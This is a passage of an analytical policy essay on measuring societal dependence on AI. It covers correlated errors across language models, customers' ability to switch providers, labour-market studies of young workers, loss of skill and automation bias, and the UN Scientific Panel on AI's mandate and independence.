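Some measurements support the 2026 Safety Report's warning that models from different developers may share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. On average, two models gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions that both got wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so models guessing at random would have agreed a third of the time. In another collection of 349 models,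 where most questions had ten possible answers, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guesses.

Models from the same company agreed more often. Accurate models were also especially likely to share errors, even when they came from different companies. This is more worrying because a hospital choosing a model and a backup will presumably want two of the most accurate, and those are the most likely to make the same errors.

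The overlap is sometimes almost total and has no visible cause. A model from Google and one from the software company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

The same problem weakens the common safeguard of having one model check another's work. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

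They also simulated a job market with up to 20 employers, each of which interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a language model picked at random to rank the applicants, about 20% got none. Some of those people were probably unsuited to the job, and sensible human recruiters would have rejected them too, so the gap overstates the effect of shared errors. But the simulation shows how an applicant could get much the same decision from 20 separate employers.

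These results need some caution because they come from exam questions, which are very different from hospital records, and from models that date from 2025 or earlier. Mistakes in the answer key could also partly explain why accurate models appear more alike, since good models would agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. However, Kim and colleagues cite separate work by Goel and colleagues, who adjusted for accuracy and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

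In the outage calculation, shared errors can make the share of work that fails larger than any one company's market share. If the two largest providers' models misread the same kind of prescription, 80% of that work is affected, even though both companies and all their clouds are running normally. A monitor could track shared errors fairly cheaply by giving the leading models the same realistic tasks every few months and keeping the tasks secret so that developers couldn't train on them. Of all the indicators here, this one needs the least cooperation from companies, because anyone with access to the models can run the test.

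### Whether customers could simply switch

A serious objection to these concerns is that customers can change models. Many products use a model through an API, and a programmer may be able to switch a simple product to another developer's model in an afternoon. Customers also have more alternatives than they used to. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), the number of developers at the "economic frontier", which the OECD defines by the quality and price of their models, rose from two to eight in three years. Developers typically stay at that frontier for only a few months before others overtake them.

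This is good evidence against the first step of the 2025 argument, that high costs leave few suppliers. Costs continued to rise. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025 cost $7 billion, and that the figure for leading systems had been doubling every year. Competitors still entered the market because investors were willing to fund them. That supercomputer belonged to xAI, which was founded only in 2023. Eight developers are still not many, but the number has risen, whereas the argument implies that it should have fallen.

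The OECD's finding that developers overtake one another is weaker evidence about switching, because a hospital doesn't necessarily change models whenever the lead changes. Before switching, it would have to recheck the drug summaries and rewrite instructions that staff had tuned to the old model's behavior, and it might need a regulator's approval. An advertising agency could skip most of this. Substitution times probably range from minutes to months, depending on the work, and are likely to be longest where an interruption does the most harm.

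Switching also becomes harder when everyone tries it at once. If the largest provider in the example fails, the other two would have to double their output to replace it. With 20% spare capacity, they could take over only a fifth of the lost work. Jackson and Hogg report that demand for AI infrastructure often exceeds supply, so even 20% may be optimistic. A drill in which one hospital switches successfully therefore doesn't show that every hospital could switch at the same time, and a monitor would also need to estimate spare capacity.

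Further down the supply chain, switching is slower for everyone. Nvidia's software, CUDA, has in effect become the standard for programming AI chips, and Jackson and Hogg cite it as one reason rivals have struggled to catch up. Building a data centre to replace a lost one takes years.

The ease of switching should thus be measured for each kind of work, but there is very little data to start from. The OECD notes that even data on market shares are difficult to obtain. Of the inputs in the worked example, economists know best how to measure the market shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, but a government that tried the calculation today would have to estimate those too.

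## Measuring effects on work, skill and judgement

In the outage calculation, the damage depended more on how well people could carry on without AI than on the size of the provider that failed. Both international bodies report a good deal on AI and people at work, but most of it concerns the number of jobs, who gets them and what they pay. That research is careful and improving quickly, but it does not address how well people can carry on without AI, which a monitor of dependence would need to measure.

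### How the two bodies treat jobs

The 2026 Safety Report's section on the labour market starts with "exposure". A job is exposed if it includes tasks that AI could technically perform or help with. Bengio and colleagues put the exposed share at around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Actual use of AI varies much more between countries, from over half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore to under 10% in many poorer countries.

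Most workplace experiments find that people produce 15–30% more when they use AI. The effect on employment depends on demand. A translation agency whose staff become 25% more productive could take on more clients or do the same work with a fifth fewer people.

Bengio and colleagues call the early evidence on employment mixed. On one freelance platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. National studies from Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and total employment, but other studies found that employment was falling among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Most of this research relies on estimates of how exposed each occupation is to AI, because few countries have data on which occupations use it.

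The UN Panel covers the subject more briefly in its report, focusing on tasks, new kinds of work and job quality rather than simple displacement. It also warns of "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI, especially when companies publicly attribute layoffs to the technology. The panel cites two studies to show that the evidence is mixed. One found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while the other found effects close to zero in Danish data. The panel concludes that "the same technology can produce different outcomes in different institutional environments".

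That may well be true, but these two studies are poor evidence for it.

### The American payroll study

The American figure comes from the records of ADP, which processes other firms' payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), in its latest version from August 2026, follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracks employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026.

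Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure is a 19% shortfall because, for every 100 young workers at the start, the most exposed groups now have 89, which is 19% less than the 110 in the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the data show no sign of job losses across the economy. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The falls were largest in occupations where people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to automate tasks rather than just help with them.

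The Panel's "roughly 15%" therefore needs updating. The first version of the paper used data up to July 2025 and reported a 13% decline. The second version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), added two months of data and reported 16%. Both figures adjusted for shocks to individual firms. In 2026 the team switched to the simpler comparison above and recalculated the July 2025 figure as 15%. On that measure, the decline grew from 15% to 19% in eleven months. The published figures of 13%, 16% and 19% don't form a consistent series, because the last uses a different measure from the first two. Any monitor will sometimes have to improve an indicator, and it should recalculate the old values when it does.

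Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and say that they haven't shown that AI caused them. Three of their own checks justify the caution:

- When they account for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from about 18% to 9%. This is hard to interpret. The pandemic may have hurt graduates for unrelated reasons, or AI may be best at exactly the things that colleges teach.
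- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Their relative position for young workers rose by 13 percentage points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by 30, so a little under half of the fall only reversed the boom.
- A large government survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data over a similar period.

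The last check matters most for a national estimate, because ADP's clients have a larger share of large firms and AI-exposed jobs than the country as a whole. The direction of the change is therefore better established than its size.

### The Danish study

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had information on who uses AI, which the American team lacked. They worked with the national statistics office to survey workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, in late 2023 and again in late 2024. In the second round, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded. The researchers then linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations up to December 2024.

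The study compared changes in chatbot users' earnings and hours after November 2022 with those of similar non-users. The difference was close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. That held even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. Encouraging chatbot use also had little effect on the total hours worked at a workplace, judging by a comparison with workplaces that didn't encourage it.

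However, Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark too, much like the American pattern. The decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The early-career share of jobs in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points, and they calculate that encouragement of chatbots could account for at most 0.14 points of that.

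The two studies agree on the question they both examined. The Panel's members compared a result about occupations in one country with a result about employers in another, and attributed the difference to the countries. Humlum and Vestergaard consider Denmark a good test case partly because hiring and firing cost about as little there as in the United States, so institutions are an especially unlikely explanation for the difference.

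### How both results can be right

Two hypothetical hospitals each used to hire ten junior clerks a year. One adopts AI to draft letters and cuts its intake to eight. The other has no AI but also cuts its intake to eight, because money is tight and its managers expect to buy AI soon. Both keep hiring the same number of porters, whose work AI can't do.

A researcher using the American method would compare clerks with porters and find a 20% fall in hiring in the exposed job. Using the Danish method, the same researcher would compare the two hospitals and find no effect of adoption. The results would differ even with correct calculations, because the American method captures anything that affects exposed occupations, including tight budgets, while the Danish method excludes anything that affects users and non-users alike, including cuts managers make in anticipation of AI.

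Humlum and Vestergaard discuss this weakness and argue that such spillovers are small, partly because 99.5% of non-users told them that chatbots had not affected their earnings. This evidence is more reassuring about people with jobs than about young people who were not hired, since everyone in the survey was working in one of the 11 occupations when the researchers drew the sample.

The studies also cover different periods. The Danish records stop in December 2024, but the American gap kept widening for another year and a half, while AI became much more capable. A third Danish survey round would be very useful.

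Total employment is a poor guide to AI's effect on young workers, because they are a small part of it. According to *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), workers under 30 are about a quarter of US employment, so a fall of around 8% among them reduces the total by only about 2%. Unemployment figures can also miss the change, because a young person who is never hired as a programmer is not recorded as an unemployed programmer.

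### Newer studies from 2026

The best support for this reading comes from France, where both the "American" and the "Danish" results appeared. In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, written for the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Yet firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as others.

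Recent graduates as a group do not seem to be in crisis. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined American survey data for June to August 2026, which they thought might be the first summer when AI use was widespread enough to show an effect. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when they included people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed, but it still had not risen significantly.

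This is good evidence against a sudden collapse. It is consistent with the payroll study, in which growth in less exposed occupations left total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds only about 2% lower. Total employment doesn't show changes in occupation, because a graduate who hoped to write software and now manages a shop still counts as employed.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines whether young people in these occupations always suffer when hiring slows, by comparing recent changes in two sets of US government data with earlier episodes. In those episodes, employment in exposed jobs fell for both younger and older workers. In the recent data, the estimate is negative for younger workers and slightly positive, though imprecise, for older ones. The paper stresses that these comparisons are relative, so the number of young people at work may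 not have fallen.

Most of these studies come from rich countries, as the Panel's members acknowledge. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) extends the work to 41 countries. Its model separates two effects of adopting AI that can cancel each other out. A more productive firm may want more staff of every kind, while AI takes over some of the tasks that particular groups of workers do.

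### What employment figures miss

Suppose a hospital's records office has 40 clerks, on the same pay and hours, both before it adopts AI and five years afterwards. Over that time, the number who can find a patient's history and book an operating theatre without AI falls from 36 to eight. Every study described so far would correctly find no effect on employment, but would miss that the hospital can no longer run safely through an AI outage.

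Denmark may already contain many such offices. Humlum and Vestergaard found that work had changed a lot while earnings stayed stable. Most chatbot users (85%) said they used the time they saved for other tasks. At workplaces with active AI initiatives, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. The researchers conclude that change is happening "on margins that conventional economic statistics do not capture". They didn't test whether workers could still do the old tasks without AI.

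One outcome in the official records, occupation, did change. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have switched occupation, most clearly into IT support and, to some extent, office work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other Danish workers. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may give newcomers expertise that they would otherwise lack. This is good for the workers, but it may also be an early sign of dependence, because someone who entered IT support with a chatbot's help might not be able to do the job without it. Earnings data cannot show whether this is so, because they do not distinguish workers who have learned from the chatbot from those who merely pass on its answers.

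The fall in junior hiring could add to the problem later. Senior staff who learned their work before AI will retire, and employers are now hiring fewer of the juniors who would replace them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the possibility that AI is affecting the career ladder, but their data can't show what this will do to skills in ten years.

Job figures can also overstate dependence. A hospital that replaces half its clerks with AI may still be well prepared to work without it if the remaining clerks practise the paper procedure every month. Job figures are therefore useful background for monitoring dependence, but they can't replace a measure of what people are able to do.

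### Evidence on weakened skills

The 2026 Safety Report comes closer to this question in its section on human autonomy. It cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began using AI support. The report doesn't specify whether this means six percentage points or 6% of the earlier rate. The difference matters because a six-point fall, for example from 30% to 24%, would mean that the clinicians were missing a fifth of the tumours they used to find.

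Even so, this is the right kind of measurement because it tests the same skill without AI before and after adoption, in a job where mistakes matter. But three months is a short time, and one clinical study can't represent medicine, let alone law or accounting.

Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. This is much weaker evidence, because the participants assessed themselves and people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more.

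The UN Panel's best evidence on skill comes from a randomised trial in Türkiye with nearly a thousand secondary students learning mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, and students with a tutoring system that gave hints and led them through the steps did 127% better. But on a later test, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring system reduced this harm.

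A school that looked only at practice scores would have called the ordinary chatbot a success. The trial also shows that loss of skill depends partly on the tool's design. This makes measurement more worthwhile, because a school that detects the problem can switch to a better tool. The United Nations report omits how much worse the students did on the later test, although that number would be more useful to a monitor than the other two.

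### Evidence on weakened judgement

People can keep a skill and still fail to use it. A nurse may know that a dose is far too high but approve it because the software suggested it and is usually right. This is automation bias, and measuring it requires different tests from those used to measure loss of skill.

In the main experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. They were less likely to correct the errors when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The effect of effort is encouraging in one respect, because a hospital can redesign a screen to make rejecting a suggestion as easy as accepting it. The effect of attitudes is more troubling for anyone monitoring dependence on AI. If AI improves and people come to trust it more, they may check it less, so that errors become rarer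 but each one is more likely to get through.

Labelling data for an experiment is also very different from prescribing drugs. Bengio and colleagues note that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. One experiment therefore can't show how strong the bias is across a profession, let alone a country.

The section's other well-known statistic comes from OpenAI, which found that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Bengio and colleagues estimate elsewhere that 0.07% of weekly users is about 490,000 people, which implies that 0.15% is over a million.

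Emotional attachment isn't systemic dependence as defined here, because no essential work stops when a companion chatbot goes offline. The figure is still interesting because it covers a whole user base and OpenAI could update it every week, whereas the studies of skill each cover a small group for a short time. But only OpenAI has the data, and the company decides which messages count as a sign of attachment.

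### Testing people without their AI

The simplest way to measure dependence on AI at work is to have people do the work without it, once before their employer adopts AI and at regular intervals afterwards. A comparison group is also needed, because skills can decline for other reasons, such as staff shortages. The invented figures below show the share of test cases that hospital staff handle correctly.

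| | Before adoption | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Wards that adopt AI, tested with it | – | 95% |
| Wards that adopt AI, tested without it | 90% | 81% |
| Wards that don't adopt AI | 90% | 87% |

With AI, the adopting wards' everyday performance has improved from 90% to 95%, and productivity statistics would pick up this gain. Without AI, their performance has fallen nine points, from 90% to 81%. Staff elsewhere fell by three points, so AI probably accounts for about six of the nine. In an outage, the relevant figure is the full drop from 95% to 81%, because patients will feel it on the first day whatever its causes.

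By the usual statistical formulas, such a test needs about 500 independent cases per round to reliably detect a fall from 90% to 84%. The few hundred hospitals, banks and tax offices suggested earlier as a sample could supply these if each contributed a few. The cases have to stay equally difficult from round to round, and medical cases should take place in a simulator so that no patient bears the risk.

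Repeatedly testing the same people would miss newcomers who have always worked with AI, because they have no earlier performance without it to compare against. A survey of existing staff could show stable abilities while the workforce as a whole became less able each year, as recruits who never had those skills replaced people who left. A monitor should therefore also compare each year's recruits with earlier recruits after the same time in the job.

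For judgement, the 2026 Safety Report mentions "reliance drills", which organisations can use to check whether staff depend too heavily on AI. An organisation might plant known errors in the AI's output and count how many the staff catch. The result should be read alongside the unaided test. If nurses pass the unaided test but miss the planted errors, they need better screens or more time to check. If they fail both, they need retraining, and the hospital shouldn't count on them to supervise the AI.

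Drills that make people work without AI have drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues point out that people often hand work to AI because it is convenient, so a drill gives up some of the benefit and goes against what they want. Staff may also suspect that their managers will use the results against them, which is a good reason to publish results about organisations and never about individuals.

A deeper objection is that losing a skill is often harmless, and handing a task to a machine can free people to think about harder things. Few people can still do long division quickly, and nobody proposes to monitor this. But depending on calculators carries little risk, because they are cheap, work offline and aren't changed by supplier updates. A monitor could accept the objection in most cases and test only the skills needed to keep essential services going if AI failed. These would be few, such as checking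 a drug dose or restarting a payment system, so the drills would stay affordable.

### From individuals to society

Even a good set of drills would describe only particular workplaces. Both bodies acknowledge that it is harder to draw conclusions about a whole society. Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility that weaker decision-making could leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, and that many small changes could build up until they crossed a threshold. They call this highly speculative and write that "empirical methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects are lacking".

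The UN Panel describes the same gap when it says that snapshots (engagement metrics, documented harms and case studies) miss "the cumulative trajectory". More of these snapshots wouldn't show a trend, because they cover different people and measure different things. The Panel also says that researchers poorly understand how individual interactions with AI come to affect society.

These admissions are a stronger reason not to use either body as a monitor than any dispute over the 15%. An assessment can reconcile conflicting labour studies, but not studies of a quantity that nobody has measured more than once. The American and Danish labour results don't conflict, which a careful assessment would have noted.

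In the United Nations report, the Panel's members call for updated statistical systems and the access to developers' data mentioned earlier. They want the measurement to protect privacy and keep costs down. Statistics offices can contribute a lot, as in Denmark, where the office could survey a sample of workers about AI through their official digital mailboxes and link the answers to years of tax records. Developers' data would help to show which occupations use AI and for which tasks, but not what happens when AI is unavailable.

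The members list what countries could then track: productivity, jobs, wages, trade, firm performance and distribution. These are all worth knowing, but the list leaves out whether people can still work without AI. The omission is surprising, because the same report argues in its governance chapter that a country's capacity depends partly on how AI affects skill and overreliance. If governments updated their statistics to match the list, they would learn much more about AI's effects on the economy, but the figures would still show 40 capable clerks at the hospital that has only eight.

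## Mandate and access: what the UN Panel may do

Someone has to test a hospital's clerks to find out how many can still work without AI, and the hospital has to allow it. Doing this across many countries would take official standing, money and the cooperation of companies. The UN Panel has the standing, because the General Assembly created it and hears from it up to twice a year. Its founding resolution lets it write about dependence at any time, but gives it no way to obtain data that companies or governments choose not to share.

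### From an advisory report to a resolution

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened the temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI. It spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the international discussion of AI and, according to Minkara, concluded that governments needed a factual basis for that discussion. Its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue.

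Member states took up both ideas in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and left the details to later negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. Those negotiations produced resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Panel was therefore meant to address a lack of shared knowledge, and a good review of research does much to provide that knowledge. A lack of measurements is a separate problem that had little influence on the Panel's design.

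### The terms, read for a monitor

The table sets the main terms of the resolution beside their use to someone who wants to track dependence.

| Subject | Term | Use to a monitor of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 experts in a personal capacity, for three years, with at most two of the same nationality or affiliation | Members owe no government a convenient answer, but all 40 terms end in February 2029, which is early in the life of a data series |
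| Annual report | One a year, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | Often enough to follow a slow loss of skill, but not an outage |
| Thematic briefs | As the Panel "deems necessary" | The Panel could publish one on dependence without anyone's permission |
| Working groups | As needed | The Panel could add one on dependence to its present seven |
| Outside experts | Informal consultation | The Panel could question hospitals and cloud providers, which wouldn't have to answer |
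| General Assembly | Updates up to twice a year | Every government can hear a warning, but none has to respond |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The Panel presents its report there each year | The warning gets a public discussion of up to two days |

The Panel has few firm duties. It must produce the annual report by "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and then present it. The words "monitor", "indicator" and "early warning" don't appear in the resolution. The UN's FAQ attributes the idea of an early-warning role to the Secretary-General, and some governments assume the Panel has that role. At a General Assembly briefing in June 2026, Uganda repeated the phrase, and Indonesia asked how a body with an early-warning role would spot questions that science had not yet answered.

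The United Nations FAQ also calls the Panel a "standing" mechanism, in contrast to the temporary advisory body, and describes it as filling a gap that no existing body addresses. This is a fair claim about regular assessment within the UN, but it doesn't amount to a duty to monitor. A standing body may still depend on others to start its work, as a court depends on others to bring cases.

The Panel's permanence is not guaranteed. Under the last paragraph of the resolution, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027. The resolution has no rule on what happens if the Assembly makes no decision, or on who replaces the members in 2029. Anyone planning a ten-year series of measurements would want both points settled first.

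### What the Panel could do without new powers

The resolution does not prevent the Panel from printing the same table of figures, with fixed definitions, in every annual report, as long as the figures come from published work. For example, if a statistics office started asking hospitals every year whether they could run for three days without AI, the Panel could collect the answers, compare countries and point out changes.

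The Panel could also describe the missing measurements in detail. It is not permitted to tell a government to survey its hospitals, but it could explain what question such a survey would need to include and how many hospitals would have to answer. That seems compatible with a non-prescriptive mandate, although it is close to recommending the survey.

A survey by the Panel itself would be harder to defend as a synthesis of existing research. India's delegate, at the June briefing, called for "strict adherence to the agreed mandate, scope, and modalities" and could reasonably object. (A member with a university laboratory could run the survey there, and the Panel could review the results once they were published, preferably without that member's help.)

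Another paragraph of the resolution comes closer to data collection, but it applies to UN agencies rather than the Panel. It encourages them to take the Panel's work into account when they help countries build AI capacity, including by "conducting research, mapping and analysis" and reporting on progress. An agency such as WHO could argue that this capacity includes being able to run a hospital safely when its AI fails. The resolution would not require the agency to study this, and the agency would have to pay for the work from its own budget.

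### No right to data and no power to trigger action

The resolution does not require companies or governments to give the Panel information. If the Panel asked a developer how many hospitals use a model the developer plans to retire, the developer could answer, refuse, or answer on condition that the Panel keep the number secret. A secret number would be of little use in the Panel's report, because the report's value depends on others being able to check it.

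When the Panel's co-chair Maria Ressa presented the preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026, she told companies that governments now had the Panel's evidence but that there was "far more that no one outside your walls can see", according to the UN's *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the session. She added that the Panel had no mandate to tell them what to do about it. Under the resolution she could only appeal to their conscience, and she said she had to believe it mattered to them as well.

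The presenter for the working group on AI science described the same weakness in safety testing, which relies on developers' goodwill and on what they choose to reveal. Dependence is probably even harder to study from outside, because testing a model doesn't show which hospitals use it.

The Panel's one modest means of pressure would be to publish the questions it asked and the names of the companies that didn't answer. Nothing in the resolution forbids this, and the UN doesn't review or approve the Panel's findings. Even if the companies still didn't answer, a yearly table of the gaps would at least show governments which facts they were missing and which companies had them. The Panel's members might not agree to publish it, since some of them work for such companies.

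The resolution also gives the Panel no power to trigger a response. According to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the European Union's delegate asked at the June briefing how the Panel would, without overstepping its mandate, say that its findings clearly pointed to a need for action. Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations, because doing so would politicise it very quickly and make it hard to stick to the facts. He said the Global Dialogue would bring in the values and choices of different countries.

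That division of labour is sensible for an assessment but difficult for a monitor, because the Global Dialogue has no power to act either. It is a platform for discussion whose co-chairs summarise each meeting. If the Panel found in August that most hospitals in a region couldn't survive the loss of one supplier, it could publish a brief and wait for its next meeting with the Assembly, but no ministry or regulator would have a duty to reply.

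### The military exclusion

The Panel and the Dialogue may deal only with the "non-military domain". Negotiators tightened this limit during drafting. The second revision, which the UN circulated in June 2025, only recalled that the Global Digital Compact concerned non-military matters. By the fourth revision, in July, the text confined both bodies' activities to that domain, and the final version is nearly the same.

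Asked about AI in war zones in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres said he hoped the Panel would help clarify how armed forces use the technology. The resolution rules that out, as Russia reminded the co-chairs in June. Bengio confirmed that the Panel had left out purely military uses but said it did cover AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks, which criminals and terrorists could also exploit.

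Most dependence falls on the civilian side of this line, but the causes of a cut-off may not. In June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. The Panel could presumably study how hospitals and firms coped. A study of why a government might cut off a supplier, and how likely it was to do so again, would soon raise questions of national security. It would therefore be easier for the Panel to measure a country's exposure to a cut-off than to estimate the chance of one.

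### Money and staff

The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. When Guterres proposed the 40 members in February 2026, a South African journalist pointed out that the UN expected to run out of money in July, the month of the first Dialogue. Guterres replied that he had no doubt about finding funds for a purpose of global interest.

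The members work without pay, according to *Towards consensus on AI science and governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. AEI worries that this makes it harder to recruit experts from poorer countries who are already short of resources. Bengio told the Assembly that most members had two or three meetings a week. He also asked for contributions towards more in-person meetings, after one in Madrid had gone well.

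Volunteers and donations may be enough for an annual review, which can cover less in a bad year, but a missed year leaves a permanent gap in a series of measurements. A monitor also needs permanent staff to maintain its definitions when its experts leave. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which also draws on the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. According to the FAQ, the secretariat provides logistical and administrative support and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel".

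This arrangement was contentious. Tony Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN bodies compete for donors and mandates, so governments wanted to limit the UN to administrative help. They were also unwilling to give that job to the digital office and preferred to draw on a wider group of agencies, but the office ended up coordinating the secretariat. Keeping UN staff out of the Panel's substantive work protects its independence but makes it harder to maintain an indicator from one group of 40 experts to the next.

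### The appointment vote

The resolution had passed by consensus, but six months later the United States asked for a recorded vote on the members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN record of the meeting. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but had serious reservations about Russia's nominee, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

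The American representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" on grounds of sovereignty. She called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. In her view, the UN shouldn't try to regulate or stifle technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition in this century.

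The Panel can't set rules or even recommend them, so the charge that it regulates AI doesn't fit its mandate. The charge of overreach is more a matter of political judgement. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, answered it in Geneva by quoting the UN Charter, which commits members to cooperate on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems. That language is broad enough to include AI.

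American opposition could still seriously hinder monitoring. The Panel depends on voluntary cooperation, and many of the companies with the most useful data are American. A developer that doesn't want to tell the Panel which hospitals use its models can now cite its own government's rejection of the Panel. Wide support from other countries doesn't remove this problem, but the European Union, Canada, South Korea and others that welcomed the Panel are large customers of those companies and could ask for some of the data themselves.

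### Independence and legitimacy

Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations. In June 2026 he argued that governments will ignore a body of this kind unless they see it as responsive to their priorities. He said it must balance this with scientists' freedom to report uncomfortable evidence, because otherwise nobody will believe it.

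The Panel handles government involvement very differently from the IPCC, although both critics and supporters call it an "IPCC for AI", according to Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, governments help to define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. All member states also decide together on rules of procedure. As a result, the climate reports take six to seven years, and Oweke notes that politics has made their approval increasingly difficult.

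The UN Panel has no such plenary. Developing countries wanted a limited channel for governments to give administrative guidance, and more say in nominations, but richer countries strongly opposed any government influence. Negotiators couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for what Oweke calls a vague resolution, so the co-chairs and vice-chairs have to both write and apply the rules.

A government that helped choose an indicator has less reason to withhold the figures for it, an effect of the choice that Oweke doesn't discuss. The Panel is free to choose an awkward indicator, such as the share of a country's hospitals that rely on a single foreign cloud, but no government has promised to supply the figures.

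Independence from companies had much wider support during the negotiations. Yet according to Oweke, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Oweke doubts that governments can shield the Panel from the industry's influence. That influence is a particular problem for work on dependence. An employee of a cloud company may know better than anyone how hospitals use its services, but would also help decide whether that use counts as a risk.

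The resolution requires members to disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated and afterwards. It doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures, or a member to step aside when one applies. The week after the preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised it for including no declarations of individual interests. It names its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth, but doesn't give amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. (Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the Panel.)

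They recommend that every member publicly declare their interests, as at the European Medicines Agency, and that the Panel have a standing committee on conflicts of interest and rules on recusal. They also recommend pooled funding, so that no government's money can be tied to a particular output. These measures would be worthwhile even for a body that only reviewed research, but they would matter more if the Panel started publishing figures that could cost a company business.

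Ressa had answered some of these concerns at the June briefing, where she named Oweke and called his question about independence the central one. She listed the Panel's safeguards: ongoing disclosure of conflicts, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who can see documents or attend meetings. Most of these prevent outsiders from checking the Panel's work as well as from interfering with it. Britain had urged the members in February to make their procedures public, and in June it asked whether they would publish their methodology. Neither co-chair answered the question in the meeting.

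The co-chairs also gave slightly different accounts of how the Panel reaches agreement. In Geneva, Ressa described the report as the minimum that all 40 members accept, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Bengio told the Assembly that some statements rest on a sufficient majority, that no member has a veto, and that members who disagree strongly can have their disagreement recorded at the end of the report. The report records no such disagreement. Tucker and colleagues would prefer the Panel to show where its members differ and say how much agreement counts as consensus.

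Ressa says the Panel requires the most evidence for the most contested findings. This helps prevent false alarms and makes the Panel's conclusions hard to dismiss, but it also means that warnings will usually come late. A gradual loss of skill would be among the last things the Panel reported, because experts can dispute it for years. Fixed indicators would help because members would have to agree on a measure only once and could then publish the results, whatever they were.

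### A definition without people

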